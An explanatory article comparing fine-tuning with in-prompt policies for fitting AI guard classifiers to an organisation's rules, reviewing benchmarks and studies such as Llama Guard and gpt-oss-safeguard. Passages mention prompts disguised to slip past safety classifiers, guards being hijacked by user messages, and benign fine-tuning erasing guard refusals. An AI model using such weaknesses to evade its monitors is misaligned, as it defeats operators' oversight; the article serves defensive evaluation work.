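# Fine-tuning versus inference-time context for tailoring safety classifiers to organisations

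## What a guard model is and the two ways to fit it to an organisation

A guard model, also called a safety classifier or guardrail, is a classifier that decides whether to allow a message, a reply or an AI agent's action. Companies run one alongside their chatbot or agent because that system's own training does not reliably stop it from leaking data, giving dangerous instructions or discussing subjects the company wants to avoid. A guard's policy is the set of written rules it applies. Each policy belongs to a deployment, which is one organisation's use of the guard, with its own users, traffic and computer systems.

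Policies differ considerably between organisations, but the guards that anyone can download usually come with general rules on topics such as violence, weapons and self-harm. An organisation can adapt a guard to its own policy by fine-tuning, which continues the guard's training on the organisation's labelled cases and changes the numbers inside the model (its weights). Or it can use context injection, which leaves the weights alone and puts the organisation's rules, examples or facts into the guard's input each time it runs. The choice depends largely on what each method requires when a rule changes or a different organisation wants to use the same guard.

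### What goes in, what comes out, and where the guard sits

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is the usual reference point. Its input has four parts (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023): a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The model answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. Software can also use the probability that the first word is "unsafe" as a score, so a cautious operator might block everything above 0.3 and a more permissive one only what exceeds 0.8.

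Llama Guard could be tailored in both ways. Customers could rewrite the rules because the category list was in the prompt, and they could retrain the model because its weights were public. According to Inan and colleagues, the moderation services of the time allowed neither, since they enforced one fixed policy and ran only behind their owners' interfaces. Llama Guard's developers reported gains on outside datasets from prompting and from further fine-tuning. In some training examples, they deleted the violated category from the prompt and changed the label to "safe", because the model could have learned to ignore the list if it had been the same in every example.

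A chatbot's guard typically checks the user's message before the model receives it and the reply before the user receives it. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement at Uber, where the agent waits for the first check and the customer waits for both. Agents need more checkpoints because they call tools, which are programs that do things like query a database or send an email. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), a framework built at Oracle, can intervene when a user writes, when a tool registers with the agent, when the agent calls a tool, when the result comes back and when the agent replies. It can allow the event, block it, return feedback so that the agent corrects itself, or pause for the user's confirmation.

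### One question, three verdicts

Suppose a customer types, "Acme reports earnings on Thursday. Should I buy the shares before then?" The chatbot drafts a reply recommending the purchase, and the guard has to classify the draft.

The draft passes under Llama Guard's original policy, whose six categories cover violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning, but not investment advice. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, sets a somewhat stricter general standard. It counts financial advice as a violation, but only if the advice lacks a disclaimer.

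A retail bank may well want its assistant to give no such answer. The first example in AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, a manual page for Amazon's guard service, is a bank that wants its assistant to avoid investment advice. The bank has legal reasons for caution. In the UK, *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) Order 2001* (2001) regulates advice to an investor on the merits of buying a particular security, which is why the named share matters. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Bloomberg put answers on whether to buy, sell or hold into a separate risk category. They accept that a disclaimer may be an adequate baseline for a general-purpose model, but doubt that it satisfies the rules on specialist firms.

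A licensed advisory firm sells this kind of answer. In this invented example, the firm's policy allows the recommendation if the reply also discloses the firm's interest in the share.

| Chatbot's draft reply | General policy | Retail bank | Licensed adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, buy before Thursday." | Allow | Block | Block |
| The same, with the disclosure | Allow | Block | Allow |
| An explanation of what an earnings report is | Allow | Allow | Allow |

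The correct label for the text in the second row is not the same for all three organisations, so a guard that receives only the text must be wrong for at least one of them, however accurate it is on the general policy. Pal and colleagues used the same fact to write test cases. They took ordinary requests to one of four assistants (office work, Slack messaging, banking, travel) and addressed them to another, producing 288 messages that are harmless and fluent but out of bounds for the assistant that receives them.

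### Two functions

Let x be the case to judge, including any conversation before it, and let θ (theta) be the weights of a general guard. Without tailoring, the guard computes f(x; θ). The two approaches change different parts of that expression:

- Fine-tuning replaces the weights and computes f(x; θ′).
- Context injection keeps the weights, adds an input c, and computes f(x, c; θ).

Fine-tuning starts from cases that people have labelled under the organisation's policy. The training program runs each case through the model, measures how far the output is from the label, and shifts the weights slightly to shrink the gap. After many steps, θ has become θ′. Inan and colleagues made Llama Guard this way, training a general language model with 7 billion weights on about three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. In the plain form f(x; θ′), the policy affects the model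 only through the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) makes this point about traditional classifiers, which are never given the rules and have to infer them from thousands of examples. If the bank then changes a rule, somebody has to relabel the affected cases and train the model again. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify note that relabelling old data is often impractical.

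Storing a complete θ′ for every organisation takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to them. For a layer whose weights form a grid W of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), so that the layer computes with W + BA. B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 in W. A provider can keep a single base model in memory and swap only the small correction, called a LoRA adapter, for each customer. LoRA is still fine-tuning, so a change of policy still requires new labels and another training run.

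Context injection tailors the guard through its prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so an edit takes effect on the next call. Inan and colleagues call it zero-shot prompting when the input holds only category names or descriptions, and few-shot prompting when it also holds examples. They used two to four examples per category, including safe ones that closely resemble violations. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) makes the policy a parameter of every request, so a financial institution and a creative-writing platform can share one running model. But the guard has to process the added text on every call, which adds expense and delay, and small formatting changes can alter its verdict. Palla and colleagues cite experiments in which replacing paragraphs with bullet points, or changing capitalisation, altered language models' output.

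The two methods can be combined, as f(x, c; θ′), by fine-tuning the guard on many policies so that it will apply one that an organisation supplies later. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) distinguish these policy-configurable guards, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from fixed-taxonomy guards, which learn a set list of harms. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a policy-configurable guard, reports that placing a new policy in the prompt does not guarantee that the model's judgement will follow it. Its developers therefore trained it on policy counterfactuals, in which the same content appears under different policies and is relabelled for each. The second row of the table above would provide an example.

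### Rules, labelled examples and organisational facts

The added input c can hold rules, labelled examples or organisational facts, and experiments that lump these together are hard to interpret. A rule states what the policy forbids or permits, such as "Do not tell a customer whether to buy, sell or hold a named security." A labelled example pairs a message, such as "Is Acme a solid company?", with its verdict, and shows where the line falls in a case that the rule leaves vague. Even a clearly worded rule may require organisational facts before the guard can apply it. For example, if the adviser may recommend shares only to clients who have signed an advisory agreement, the guard needs to know whether this customer has signed.

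Commercial products don't give rules, examples and facts equal room. AWS customers write a rule by describing a forbidden topic in up to 200 characters. They can add up to five sample phrases as examples, but only of what to block, and the form has no field for facts. In its manual, AWS also tells customers not to write exceptions into a definition, so the adviser's policy (no recommendations unless the reply carries the disclosure) does not fit.

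Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guard for the company's coding agent whose prompt has three slots for the customer to fill. Two hold rules on what to block and which exceptions to allow. The third describes the environment, meaning the web domains, storage buckets and internal services that count as inside the organisation. By default, the guard treats only the code repository the user is working in as trusted. Copying a file to a storage bucket is routine if the company owns the bucket but a leak if a stranger does, and the command may look the same either way. Fine-tuning could in principle teach a guard the current list of buckets, but not buckets created after training.

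### Counting the errors

Take an invented test of 1,000 messages, of which 100 violate the policy.

| | Guard blocks | Guard allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 violations | 80 | 20 |
| 900 acceptable messages | 45 | 855 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct (80 of 125, or 0.64). Recall is the share of violations that the guard catches (80 of 100, or 0.80). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or 0.71. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that the guard blocks (45 of 900, or 5%), and the false-negative rate is the share of violations that it lets through (20 of 100, or 20%). Pal and colleagues call these last two the false-blocked and false-approved rates. Lowering the score at which the guard blocks generally reduces false negatives and increases false positives.

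Precision and F1 depend heavily on how common violations are in the test set. If the same guard, with the same two error rates, screens 100,000 messages of which only 100 are violations, it still catches 80 but also blocks 4,995 acceptable messages, and its precision falls from 64% to 1.6%. Gehrmann and colleagues calculate that with a false-positive rate of 1% and one malicious query in 10,000, a guard wrongly blocks about 100 queries for each malicious one it catches. A test set that contains only violations gives every guard perfect precision. For that reason, Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, report only recall on two such sets. An F1 score from a benchmark full of violations is therefore a poor predictor of what an operator's customers will experience.

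Some tests require the guard to name the rules that a case breaks. Zhang and colleagues score these tests by exact match, the share of cases in which the guard names every violated rule and no other. A guard that names only rule 2 gets no credit if the reply also broke rule 5, even though it correctly blocked the reply.

### Four kinds of generalisation

Developers usually test a guard on a randomly chosen part of their labelled data that they kept out of training, as Inan and colleagues did with a quarter of theirs. This measures how well the guard generalises to new inputs under the same policy. For example, the bank's customers will ask about Acme in words that no training case contains ("worth a punt before Thursday?"), and the guard should still recognise the question. This kind of generalisation is the easiest of the four to measure, and a good result is little evidence of the other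 three.

Policies also change. Since 6 April 2026, UK firms with the right permission, including banks, have been able to offer "targeted support", which means suggestions designed for groups of customers with common characteristics. The FCA's *PS25/22* (2025) sets out the rules. A bank that obtains the permission might rewrite a blanket ban on investment suggestions to allow this support, while still refusing to say whether to buy Acme. *SingGuard* lists several kinds of policy edit, including a wider scope, a new exemption, a different requirement for evidence or intent, and a new order of priority between rules. The fine-tuned guard f(x; θ′) doesn't take the policy as an input, so its verdicts stay the same until someone retrains it. With f(x, c; θ), the bank can make the edit in c and it applies from the next call, though the guard may still misapply it.

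A new domain is a larger step because the harms themselves are unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues call a policy unseen if it contains risk categories that the training policy lacked, or gives categories a specialist meaning. They take guards trained for general safety and test them on finance and medicine. However, a guard may have learned about finance from the web text in its original training, and could use that knowledge to classify content correctly without applying the policy it is given. Zhang and colleagues try to rule this out by rewriting their hardest policies around fictional concepts, which cannot have appeared in any model's training data.

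The fourth kind is generalisation to another organisation's traffic. Two banks could adopt the same policy and still send a guard very different material if one serves students who write in slang and the other serves wealthy clients who paste in whole research notes. The share of hostile messages may differ too. Direct comparisons between organisations are rare, but Pal and colleagues come close. In their trials, a fine-tuned classifier did well on the agents in its training data and worse on new agents or after an agent's permitted scope changed. They rated its generalisation across agents as medium, and rated a general model that received each agent's scope in writing as high. A new agent brings both a new policy and new users, so we cannot tell from the ratings which of the two the fine-tuned classifier failed to handle.

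## Training experiments with guards fine-tuned on one policy or one operator's data

### Off-the-shelf guards in specialist domains

Fine-tuning is worthwhile only if general guards do poorly on specialist policies, and many do. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards, including Meta's Llama Guard series, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian, cloud providers' moderation services and a guard that runs on GPT-4o. To build their benchmark, they extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. They then used language models with weak safety training to write messages that each broke a particular rule, and paired each message with a harmless rewrite on the same topic, so roughly half of the cases are violations.

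The table gives F1 for five of the guards. "3B" means 3 billion weights.

| Guard | Social media (messaging) | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Guard running on GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
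| Azure Content Safety | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

When half the cases are violations, a guard that blocks everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Only six of the 19 guards beat that score in finance, and only four did in law. Most of the low scores come from guards that rarely flag anything. On social media, for example, average precision was 0.70 but average recall was 0.48.

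Kang and colleagues also conclude that bigger guards are not always better, partly because the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8B version (0.485 against 0.423). This is weak evidence because random guessing would do as well as the 1B model, whose F1 was between 0.46 and 0.52 in every domain, with recall in about the same range.

Newer guards cover a wider range of rules. On rules taken from Instagram, average F1 rose from 0.29 for the first Llama Guard to 0.61 for the fourth. But Llama Guard 4 scored only 0.05 on rules drawn from the EU AI Act, and slightly lower than its predecessor on hate speech. Language models wrote the test cases, so these scores are more useful for comparing guards than for predicting the error rate a bank or law firm would see.

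### Early tests of adaptation

Meta had already tried both ways of closing such gaps in 2023, with the first Llama Guard. Inan and colleagues scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision and recall over every threshold an operator might choose and equals 1 for a perfect guard. Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service each outperformed the other on its own company's policy. On Meta's own test prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's service 0.764. On OpenAI's test set, which follows OpenAI's policy, OpenAI's service scored 0.856 and Llama Guard 0.837.

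Inan and colleagues then adapted Llama Guard to OpenAI's policy by changing only the prompt. Replacing Meta's categories with OpenAI's and briefly describing them raised the score from 0.837 to 0.847. Adding a few examples per category raised it to 0.872, above the score of OpenAI's own service. The examples contributed more than the category descriptions, although the test set has only 1,680 prompts and they report no margins of error.

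Llama Guard's developers tested fine-tuning on ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 real user prompts with toxicity labels. They trained Llama Guard and Llama 2 7B, the general model they had built it from, on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training data. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the data to match what Llama 2 achieved with all of it. Its earlier training on Meta's policy had evidently made a different policy easier to learn. However, the experiments do not show whether fine-tuning or prompting works better, because the prompt examples were for OpenAI's policy and the fine-tuning was for ToxicChat's.

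An organisation with a new rule may not have even 20% of a dataset. Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, asked what Google could do with five examples. Their method, DAPT, has three steps:

1. Take five examples of the new rule, chosen at random.
2. Search the labelled cases for existing rules and pull out the 100 that most resemble those five, for instance by the words they share.
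3. Train on all 105 by prompt tuning, which freezes the model and adjusts only a short run of numbers placed in front of each input.

The model was PaLM, a 2022 Google language model with 62 billion weights. Prompt tuning leaves those weights unchanged and trains about 50,000 new numbers instead. For each test, the researchers trained PaLM on four rules and treated a fifth as new. In one dataset, the task is to make moral judgements on a five-point scale, with rules about harm, fairness, betrayal, authority and degradation. Averaged over the five rules, F1 was 22.9% without adaptation, 23.9% with five examples in the prompt, 25.4% with LoRA on the same five, and 37.4% with DAPT. F1 with DAPT was 24.2% when the 100 extra cases were random instead of similar, so the gain came from choosing relevant cases.

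The other dataset consists of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity-based hate. The measure here was AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen acceptable comment. The average AUC rose from 0.73 without adaptation to 0.89 with DAPT. With five examples alone, LoRA reached 0.79 and examples in the prompt reached 0.75, which contradicts Balashankar and colleagues' statement that no method improved on the unadapted model in that setting.

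DAPT suits a company that already has thousands of labelled cases under similar rules. The new rules in these tests were often closely related to old ones (the labels for toxic and obscene comments have a correlation of 0.68), although the reported results also include gains for rules with low correlations. A bank writing its first rule on investment advice may have no similar cases to search. Examples in the prompt performed poorly, but that result comes from a 2022 model, so it is weak evidence of how current models would use them.

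### Retraining on an operator's own traffic

DAPT adapts a classifier to a new rule, but an operator may also need to adapt one to its users, even if the rules stay the same. Meta faced this problem with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. A safety classifier checked the bot's replies and replaced any it classified as unsafe with a stock response. The classifier's training data came mostly from paid crowdworkers, whereas about 30% of the public's conversations with the bot were abusive or attempts to trick it.

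In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers label a sample of these conversations and retrained the classifier with the new labels. Its F1 for unsafe messages on data from the deployment rose from 51.42 to 98.44 out of 100.

The size of that jump is misleading because the original classifier was running while Meta collected the data. Any unsafe reply that reached a user was one it had already missed, and a test built partly from a classifier's own failures will make it look worse than it is on ordinary traffic. The retrained version's 98.44 is still a strong result, and it shows that a modest amount of an operator's own data can train a classifier to catch what it had been missing.

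After retraining, scores on three of the four public datasets moved by less than half a point, but the score on the fourth, which consists of messages that crowdworkers wrote to get past a classifier, fell from 86.21 to 78.71. Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe performance on public datasets as unaffected. The retraining mixed the deployment data with the training portions of all four public datasets, so we can't infer from the three stable scores how a classifier trained further on deployment data alone would perform.

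A company that sells guards would want to know whether training a guard on one customer's data makes it better or worse for the next customer. A fair test would take two banks with the same policy and run three guards on the second bank's traffic: one trained on the first bank's labelled cases, one trained on the second bank's own, and an untuned guard with the policy in its prompt. No study of this kind appears to have been published, perhaps because customers' conversations are confidential. The nearest substitute, BlenderBot 3, compares crowdworkers with one operator's users rather than comparing two operators. The trials at Uber compared different agents within a single company.

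### Whether training on one policy harms performance on another

There is more evidence about new policies. Liu and colleagues, most of them at Bloomberg, argue that safety fine-tuning makes guards worse at applying an unfamiliar policy than general models without that fine-tuning. They compared five guards with instruction-tuned general models from the same families. Instruction tuning trains a model to follow written requests.

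The seen policy was the MLCommons hazard list, tested on about 2,000 prompts from Aegis 2.0, a publicly available safety dataset from NVIDIA. The unseen policy covers eight financial-services risks, including misconduct, disclosure of confidential information and loss of impartiality, and has 2,333 test prompts. In both tests, each model had the relevant policy in its prompt. The experiment therefore measures how well a model applies written rules, with and without earlier training on a different set of rules.

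Each table cell gives the guard's result first and the general model's second. The last column scores how well each model named the categories that a prompt violated.

| Guard / general model | Seen policy, F1 | Financial policy, F1 | Financial policy, category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B / Llama 3.2 1B | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.22 / 0.19 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B / Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.65 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.50 |
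| ShieldGemma 2B / Gemma 2 2B | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.65 / 0.81 | 0.44 / 0.19 |
| ShieldGemma 9B / Gemma 2 9B | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.62 / 0.59 |
| Granite Guardian 8B / Granite 8B | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.83 / 0.86 | 0.25 / 0.43 |

These figures come from the paper's tables, which sometimes differ from its text. For example, the text lists 0.62 for Llama Guard 3 8B on the financial policy, but the table lists 0.65.

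On the yes-or-no task, the general model did better on the financial policy in four of the five pairs. The three middle rows support the diagnosis best. Both ShieldGemma models matched or slightly beat their counterparts on the seen policy but fell 10 to 16 points behind on the financial one. Llama Guard 3 8B was already 6 points behind on the seen policy, so only 10 points of its 16-point deficit on the financial policy can be due to the change of policy. Granite Guardian slipped only from 2 points ahead to 3 behind, and the 1B Llama Guard stayed ahead on both policies.

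The guards' problem was mostly low recall. On the financial policy, Llama Guard 3 8B and the general model Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same precision (0.80 and 0.79), but Llama Guard caught 55% of violations and Llama 3.1 caught 83%. ShieldGemma 2B wrongly flagged almost nothing, but it caught fewer than half of the violations. Liu and colleagues note that the guards also favoured precision over recall on the seen policy. An operator could therefore catch some of the missed violations by lowering the score at which the guard blocks, though Liu and colleagues did not test how many.

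The results for naming categories were nearly the opposite, with the guards doing better than the general models in four of the five pairs. ShieldGemma 2B scored more than twice as high as its counterpart. Granite Guardian, the exception, judges each category in a separate call and flagged so many that only 15% of those it named were correct. A guard can therefore be worse than a general model at deciding whether a financial prompt breaks the policy but better at naming the rule it breaks.

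The pairs also may not isolate the effect of safety training. Liu and colleagues describe Llama Guard 3 as a fine-tuned version of base Llama 3.1, which suggests that it never had the instruction tuning its counterpart received, and this may explain some of its deficit. "Seen" is also a loose description, because neither ShieldGemma nor Granite Guardian had learned the MLCommons policy itself. ShieldGemma learned four types of harm (sexual content, dangerous content, harassment and hate), and IBM trained Granite Guardian on its own list of risks.

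The results by category support the diagnosis better, because guards missed the most violations in the categories furthest from general safety rules. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 63% of the impartiality violations but only 23% of those involving personal information, which general policies also cover. Granite Guardian had a good overall F1 of 0.83 but missed 74% of the impartiality violations, while Llama 3.1 8B, which has no safety specialisation, missed 39%. An investment firm that chose Granite Guardian for its overall score would have a guard that misses most violations of one of the firm's most important rules.

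### The effect of ordinary fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues avoided the problems with the pairs by comparing each of two general models before and after conventional fine-tuning on 24,096 Aegis prompts. The arrows run from before fine-tuning to after.

| Model | Seen policy, F1 | Financial policy, F1 | Seen policy, category F1 | Financial policy, category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.72 → 0.87 | 0.54 → 0.71 | 0.17 → 0.80 | 0.19 → 0.02 |
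| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.48 → 0.80 | 0.19 → 0.01 |

Both models became much better on the policy they trained on but lost almost all ability to name financial categories, even though those categories were in their input. Liu and colleagues think the models learn shortcuts from a fixed policy to its labels instead of learning to read the policy. To prevent this, they propose Augmented Policy Training, which varies the policy from one training case to the next.

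The yes-or-no results are more mixed. Gemma lost 6 points on the financial policy, but Llama gained 17. Before training, Llama caught 98% of financial violations, but 62% of its flags were wrong. After training, it caught 55% of violations, and 99% of its flags were right. Training made it flag fewer prompts, which helps under any policy when a model starts out blocking far too much. Whether conventional fine-tuning harms this kind of transfer therefore depends on how well the model performed before training. Doubling the training set by duplicating the Aegis cases did not help, as Llama's F1 on the financial policy was 0.67 instead of 0.71.

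Conventional fine-tuning destroyed the models' ability to name categories, which is odd because the released guards were fairly good at it. One possible explanation is that the released guards' developers varied the policy during training. For the first Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues removed categories and shuffled the category numbers between cases so that the model could not memorise the list. If the developers of later guards did something similar, those guards would have had more training in reading a policy than the models in this experiment.

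The study's medical and legal tests add little. On prompts that violate medical ethics, Llama 3.2 1B caught 95% before fine-tuning and 94% after. On a benchmark based on regulations and company policies, it caught 90% before and 60% after. Both sets contain only violations, so they can't show whether the 30-point drop came with fewer false alarms.

### Further training and forgotten skills

A related risk for an organisation that starts from a finished guard is that further training may erase the guard's existing abilities. Results vary widely with the training data. *UniGuard* (2026) trained a small existing guard, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, to handle additional tasks such as checking records of agents' actions. The guard's F1 on eight standard safety benchmarks changed by an average of only 0.35 points, and by no more than about one point on any of them.

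*GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports a much greater loss of general ability. Its two compact models specialise in a fixed set of safety labels. With no extra training, they sorted bank customers' questions by purpose with 8% and 1% accuracy, against 70% for the general model GLiNER2. A broader variant reached 59%. This task requires a model to apply labels it hasn't seen, as a new policy would, although sorting banking questions isn't moderation.

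*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports the most alarming result. Three guards were trained on 2,000 harmless examples of general instructions and then given harmful prompts. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% before training to 0% afterwards, and the rate for WildGuard, a guard from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 35% to 5%. The paper concludes that harmless specialisation can destroy a guard. But the training data had no moderation labels, so it trained the guards for a different task. The test used only 20 harmful prompts and searched the output for words of refusal, though a guard is supposed to give a label rather than refuse. After training, all of Granite Guardian's outputs counted as ambiguous. The experiment is a good reason not to train a guard on an organisation's general chat data, but it is poor evidence about training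 on labelled cases.

### Small tuned guards and large prompted models

An organisation may be choosing between fine-tuning a small model and prompting a much larger one. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, October 2026) compares the two. The study comes from Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems. The small models have 400 million weights and come in two designs. An encoder reads the whole prompt at once and outputs a label, while a decoder reads from left to right and can also write text. The researchers trained the small models on 29,095 Aegis prompts, repeating most of the training runs 15 times to average out chance. They gave the large model, Ministral 3 8B, instructions but did not fine-tune it.

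The experiments measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe prompts caught and the share of safe prompts allowed, so guessing scores 50%. Three test sets came from outside the training data. WildJailbreak contains synthetic prompts, many disguised to get past safety systems, ToxicChat contains real user traffic, and OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that look alarming.

| Model | Aegis (same source as training) | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
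|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, LoRA, verdict only | 78.7% | 55.7% | 76.8% | 66.0% |
| Decoder, LoRA, verdict and reason | 82.7% | 69.0% | 84.5% | 29.1% |
| Encoder, all weights trained | 84.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 27.1% |
| Prompted 8B, verdict only | 76.8% | 77.7% | 80.2% | 2.6% |

Every tuned model beat the prompted 8B model's written verdict on familiar data, though only some did so clearly, and every one trailed it on WildJailbreak, by 8 to 23 points. Across all versions tested, the tuned models flagged 27% to 66% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, while the 8B model flagged 2% to 3%. The 8B model also caught 94.7% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, so it was not simply lenient.

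Changing the threshold wouldn't fix these false alarms, because the tuned classifiers that output a score too often scored safe prompts above unsafe ones. When Alderete and colleagues adjusted these classifiers to catch as many violations as the 8B model, they still flagged 11 to 33 times as many harmless OR-Bench prompts as it did. An operator who tested only on held-out data from the training set would have chosen the encoder and not found out about its false alarms until customers reported them.

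The study can't show that fine-tuning caused the weakness. The 8B model is about 20 times larger, belongs to another model family, and its original training data may have included the test sets. Separating the effect of size from that of method would require either a fine-tuned 8B model or a prompted 400M model that works. The study had no fine-tuned 8B model, and the untrained small models did no better than chance. The training data may also have encouraged false alarms, because repeated unsafe prompts raised the unsafe share to 59%. The study didn't directly test a guard fitted to one company's rules, since all the training used a general safety dataset.

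The researchers also found that LoRA at conventional settings was 2 to 3 points less accurate than training every weight. The gap disappeared when they searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) for both methods on the encoder, with LoRA reaching 84.4% and full training 84.1%.

The other finding is that training the LoRA decoder to follow its verdict with a one-sentence reason raised accuracy by 4 points and cut the false alarm rate on OR-Bench from 66% to 29%. Because the reason comes after the verdict, it can't influence the verdict at inference, so the benefit must come from training. A fixed sentence of the same length gave no benefit. Reasons borrowed from other prompts with the same label gave 60% of the benefit, so the content matters, but some of the gain comes from training the model to predict varied text.

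A comparison on custom policies favours fine-tuning more strongly. O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues at DynamoAI, which sells guardrails, reported it in *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025). For each policy, a language model generated up to 5,000 labelled cases from a written description of what was allowed and forbidden. The researchers fine-tuned a separate small classifier on each set and compared it with GPT-4o, which had the policy in its prompt. Human annotators labelled the test cases.

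For a policy against financial advice, the tuned classifier had an F1 of 86.15, compared with 80.07 for GPT-4o. For tax advice, GPT-4o was slightly ahead, with 83.67 against 82.50. The tuned classifiers also scored higher on general safety (87.70 against 87.07) and on prompt injection, meaning attempts to override the system's instructions (88.30 against 85.34). Only the financial policy shows a substantial difference, and the benchmark is the vendor's own. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, well behind the models an organisation could prompt today. But the classifiers were trained on generated cases rather than real customer traffic, so an organisation with a written policy and no labelled data could still fine-tune a competitive guard.

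## Benchmark tests of guards given an organisation's rules at inference

### How gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy

The prompted models in those comparisons had not been trained specifically to apply a policy. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models fine-tuned to do so. The larger model has 117 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion of them at each step. According to OpenAI, it fits on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor. The smaller has 21 billion weights and answers faster.

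OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The operator writes a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what violates the policy and what doesn't, and four to six short labelled examples close to the line.
2. The operator's software puts the policy in the system message, the slot for standing instructions, and the content to judge in the user message.
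3. The model reasons in writing, in a channel separate from its answer. The operator can set the effort to low, medium or high.
4. The model gives its verdict in the format that the policy prescribes. This can be a bare 0 or 1, a record that names the violated rule, or a record with a short rationale.
5. The operator's software decides what to do with the verdict.

The retail bank could define "recommendation" in the second part of its policy and list "Yes, buy before Thursday" as a violation in the fourth.

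OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard on the training approach behind Safety Reasoner, an internal tool. It trained Safety Reasoner to label content under a policy, rewarding labels that matched the judgement of human experts. OpenAI did not train the written reasoning directly, and its *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can misstate the policy the model was given. A compliance officer should therefore not rely on it to explain why the guard blocked something.

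The guide recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens (the words and word fragments in which models process text), or roughly 300 to 450 English words. The model can give reasonable output with a policy of about 10,000 tokens, but a long policy may confuse it. Operators can put several policies in one prompt, but the guide says this causes "small but meaningful" losses of accuracy. It advises them to compress each policy to 300 to 600 tokens, avoid words like "usually", and state which rule prevails in a conflict. The guide attributes the length advice to early testing but gives no figures for it.

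### OpenAI's own tests

In its main evaluation, OpenAI put several policies in the prompt and counted an answer as correct only if the model gave the right label under every policy. It also tested the models on its 2022 moderation data, using its internal safety policies, and on ToxicChat, using a short prompt adapted from some of those policies. The gpt-oss models in the table are the general-purpose models from which OpenAI made the guards.

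| Model | Several policies, all correct | 2022 moderation data, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

Fine-tuning added 12 to 14 points on the first test but only 3 to 4 points on the other two. Model size made little difference. The smaller guard scored less than 3 points below the larger one on the first test, and the same or higher on the other two.

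The 46.3% result is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies in each prompt. If errors on each policy were independent, the guard was right on each policy about 86% of the time if there were five per prompt, or about 93% if there were ten. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the test policies resembled those in the training data, so the result is weak evidence of how well the guard would apply an outside organisation's rules.

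A user may also write a message that tries to make the guard ignore its policy. When OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, the larger guard resisted attempts to hijack its instructions 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the general model of the same size. The smaller guard resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for its general counterpart. The guards are not designed for chatting, so this evidence is only indirect, but it suggests that fine-tuning made them somewhat easier to manipulate.

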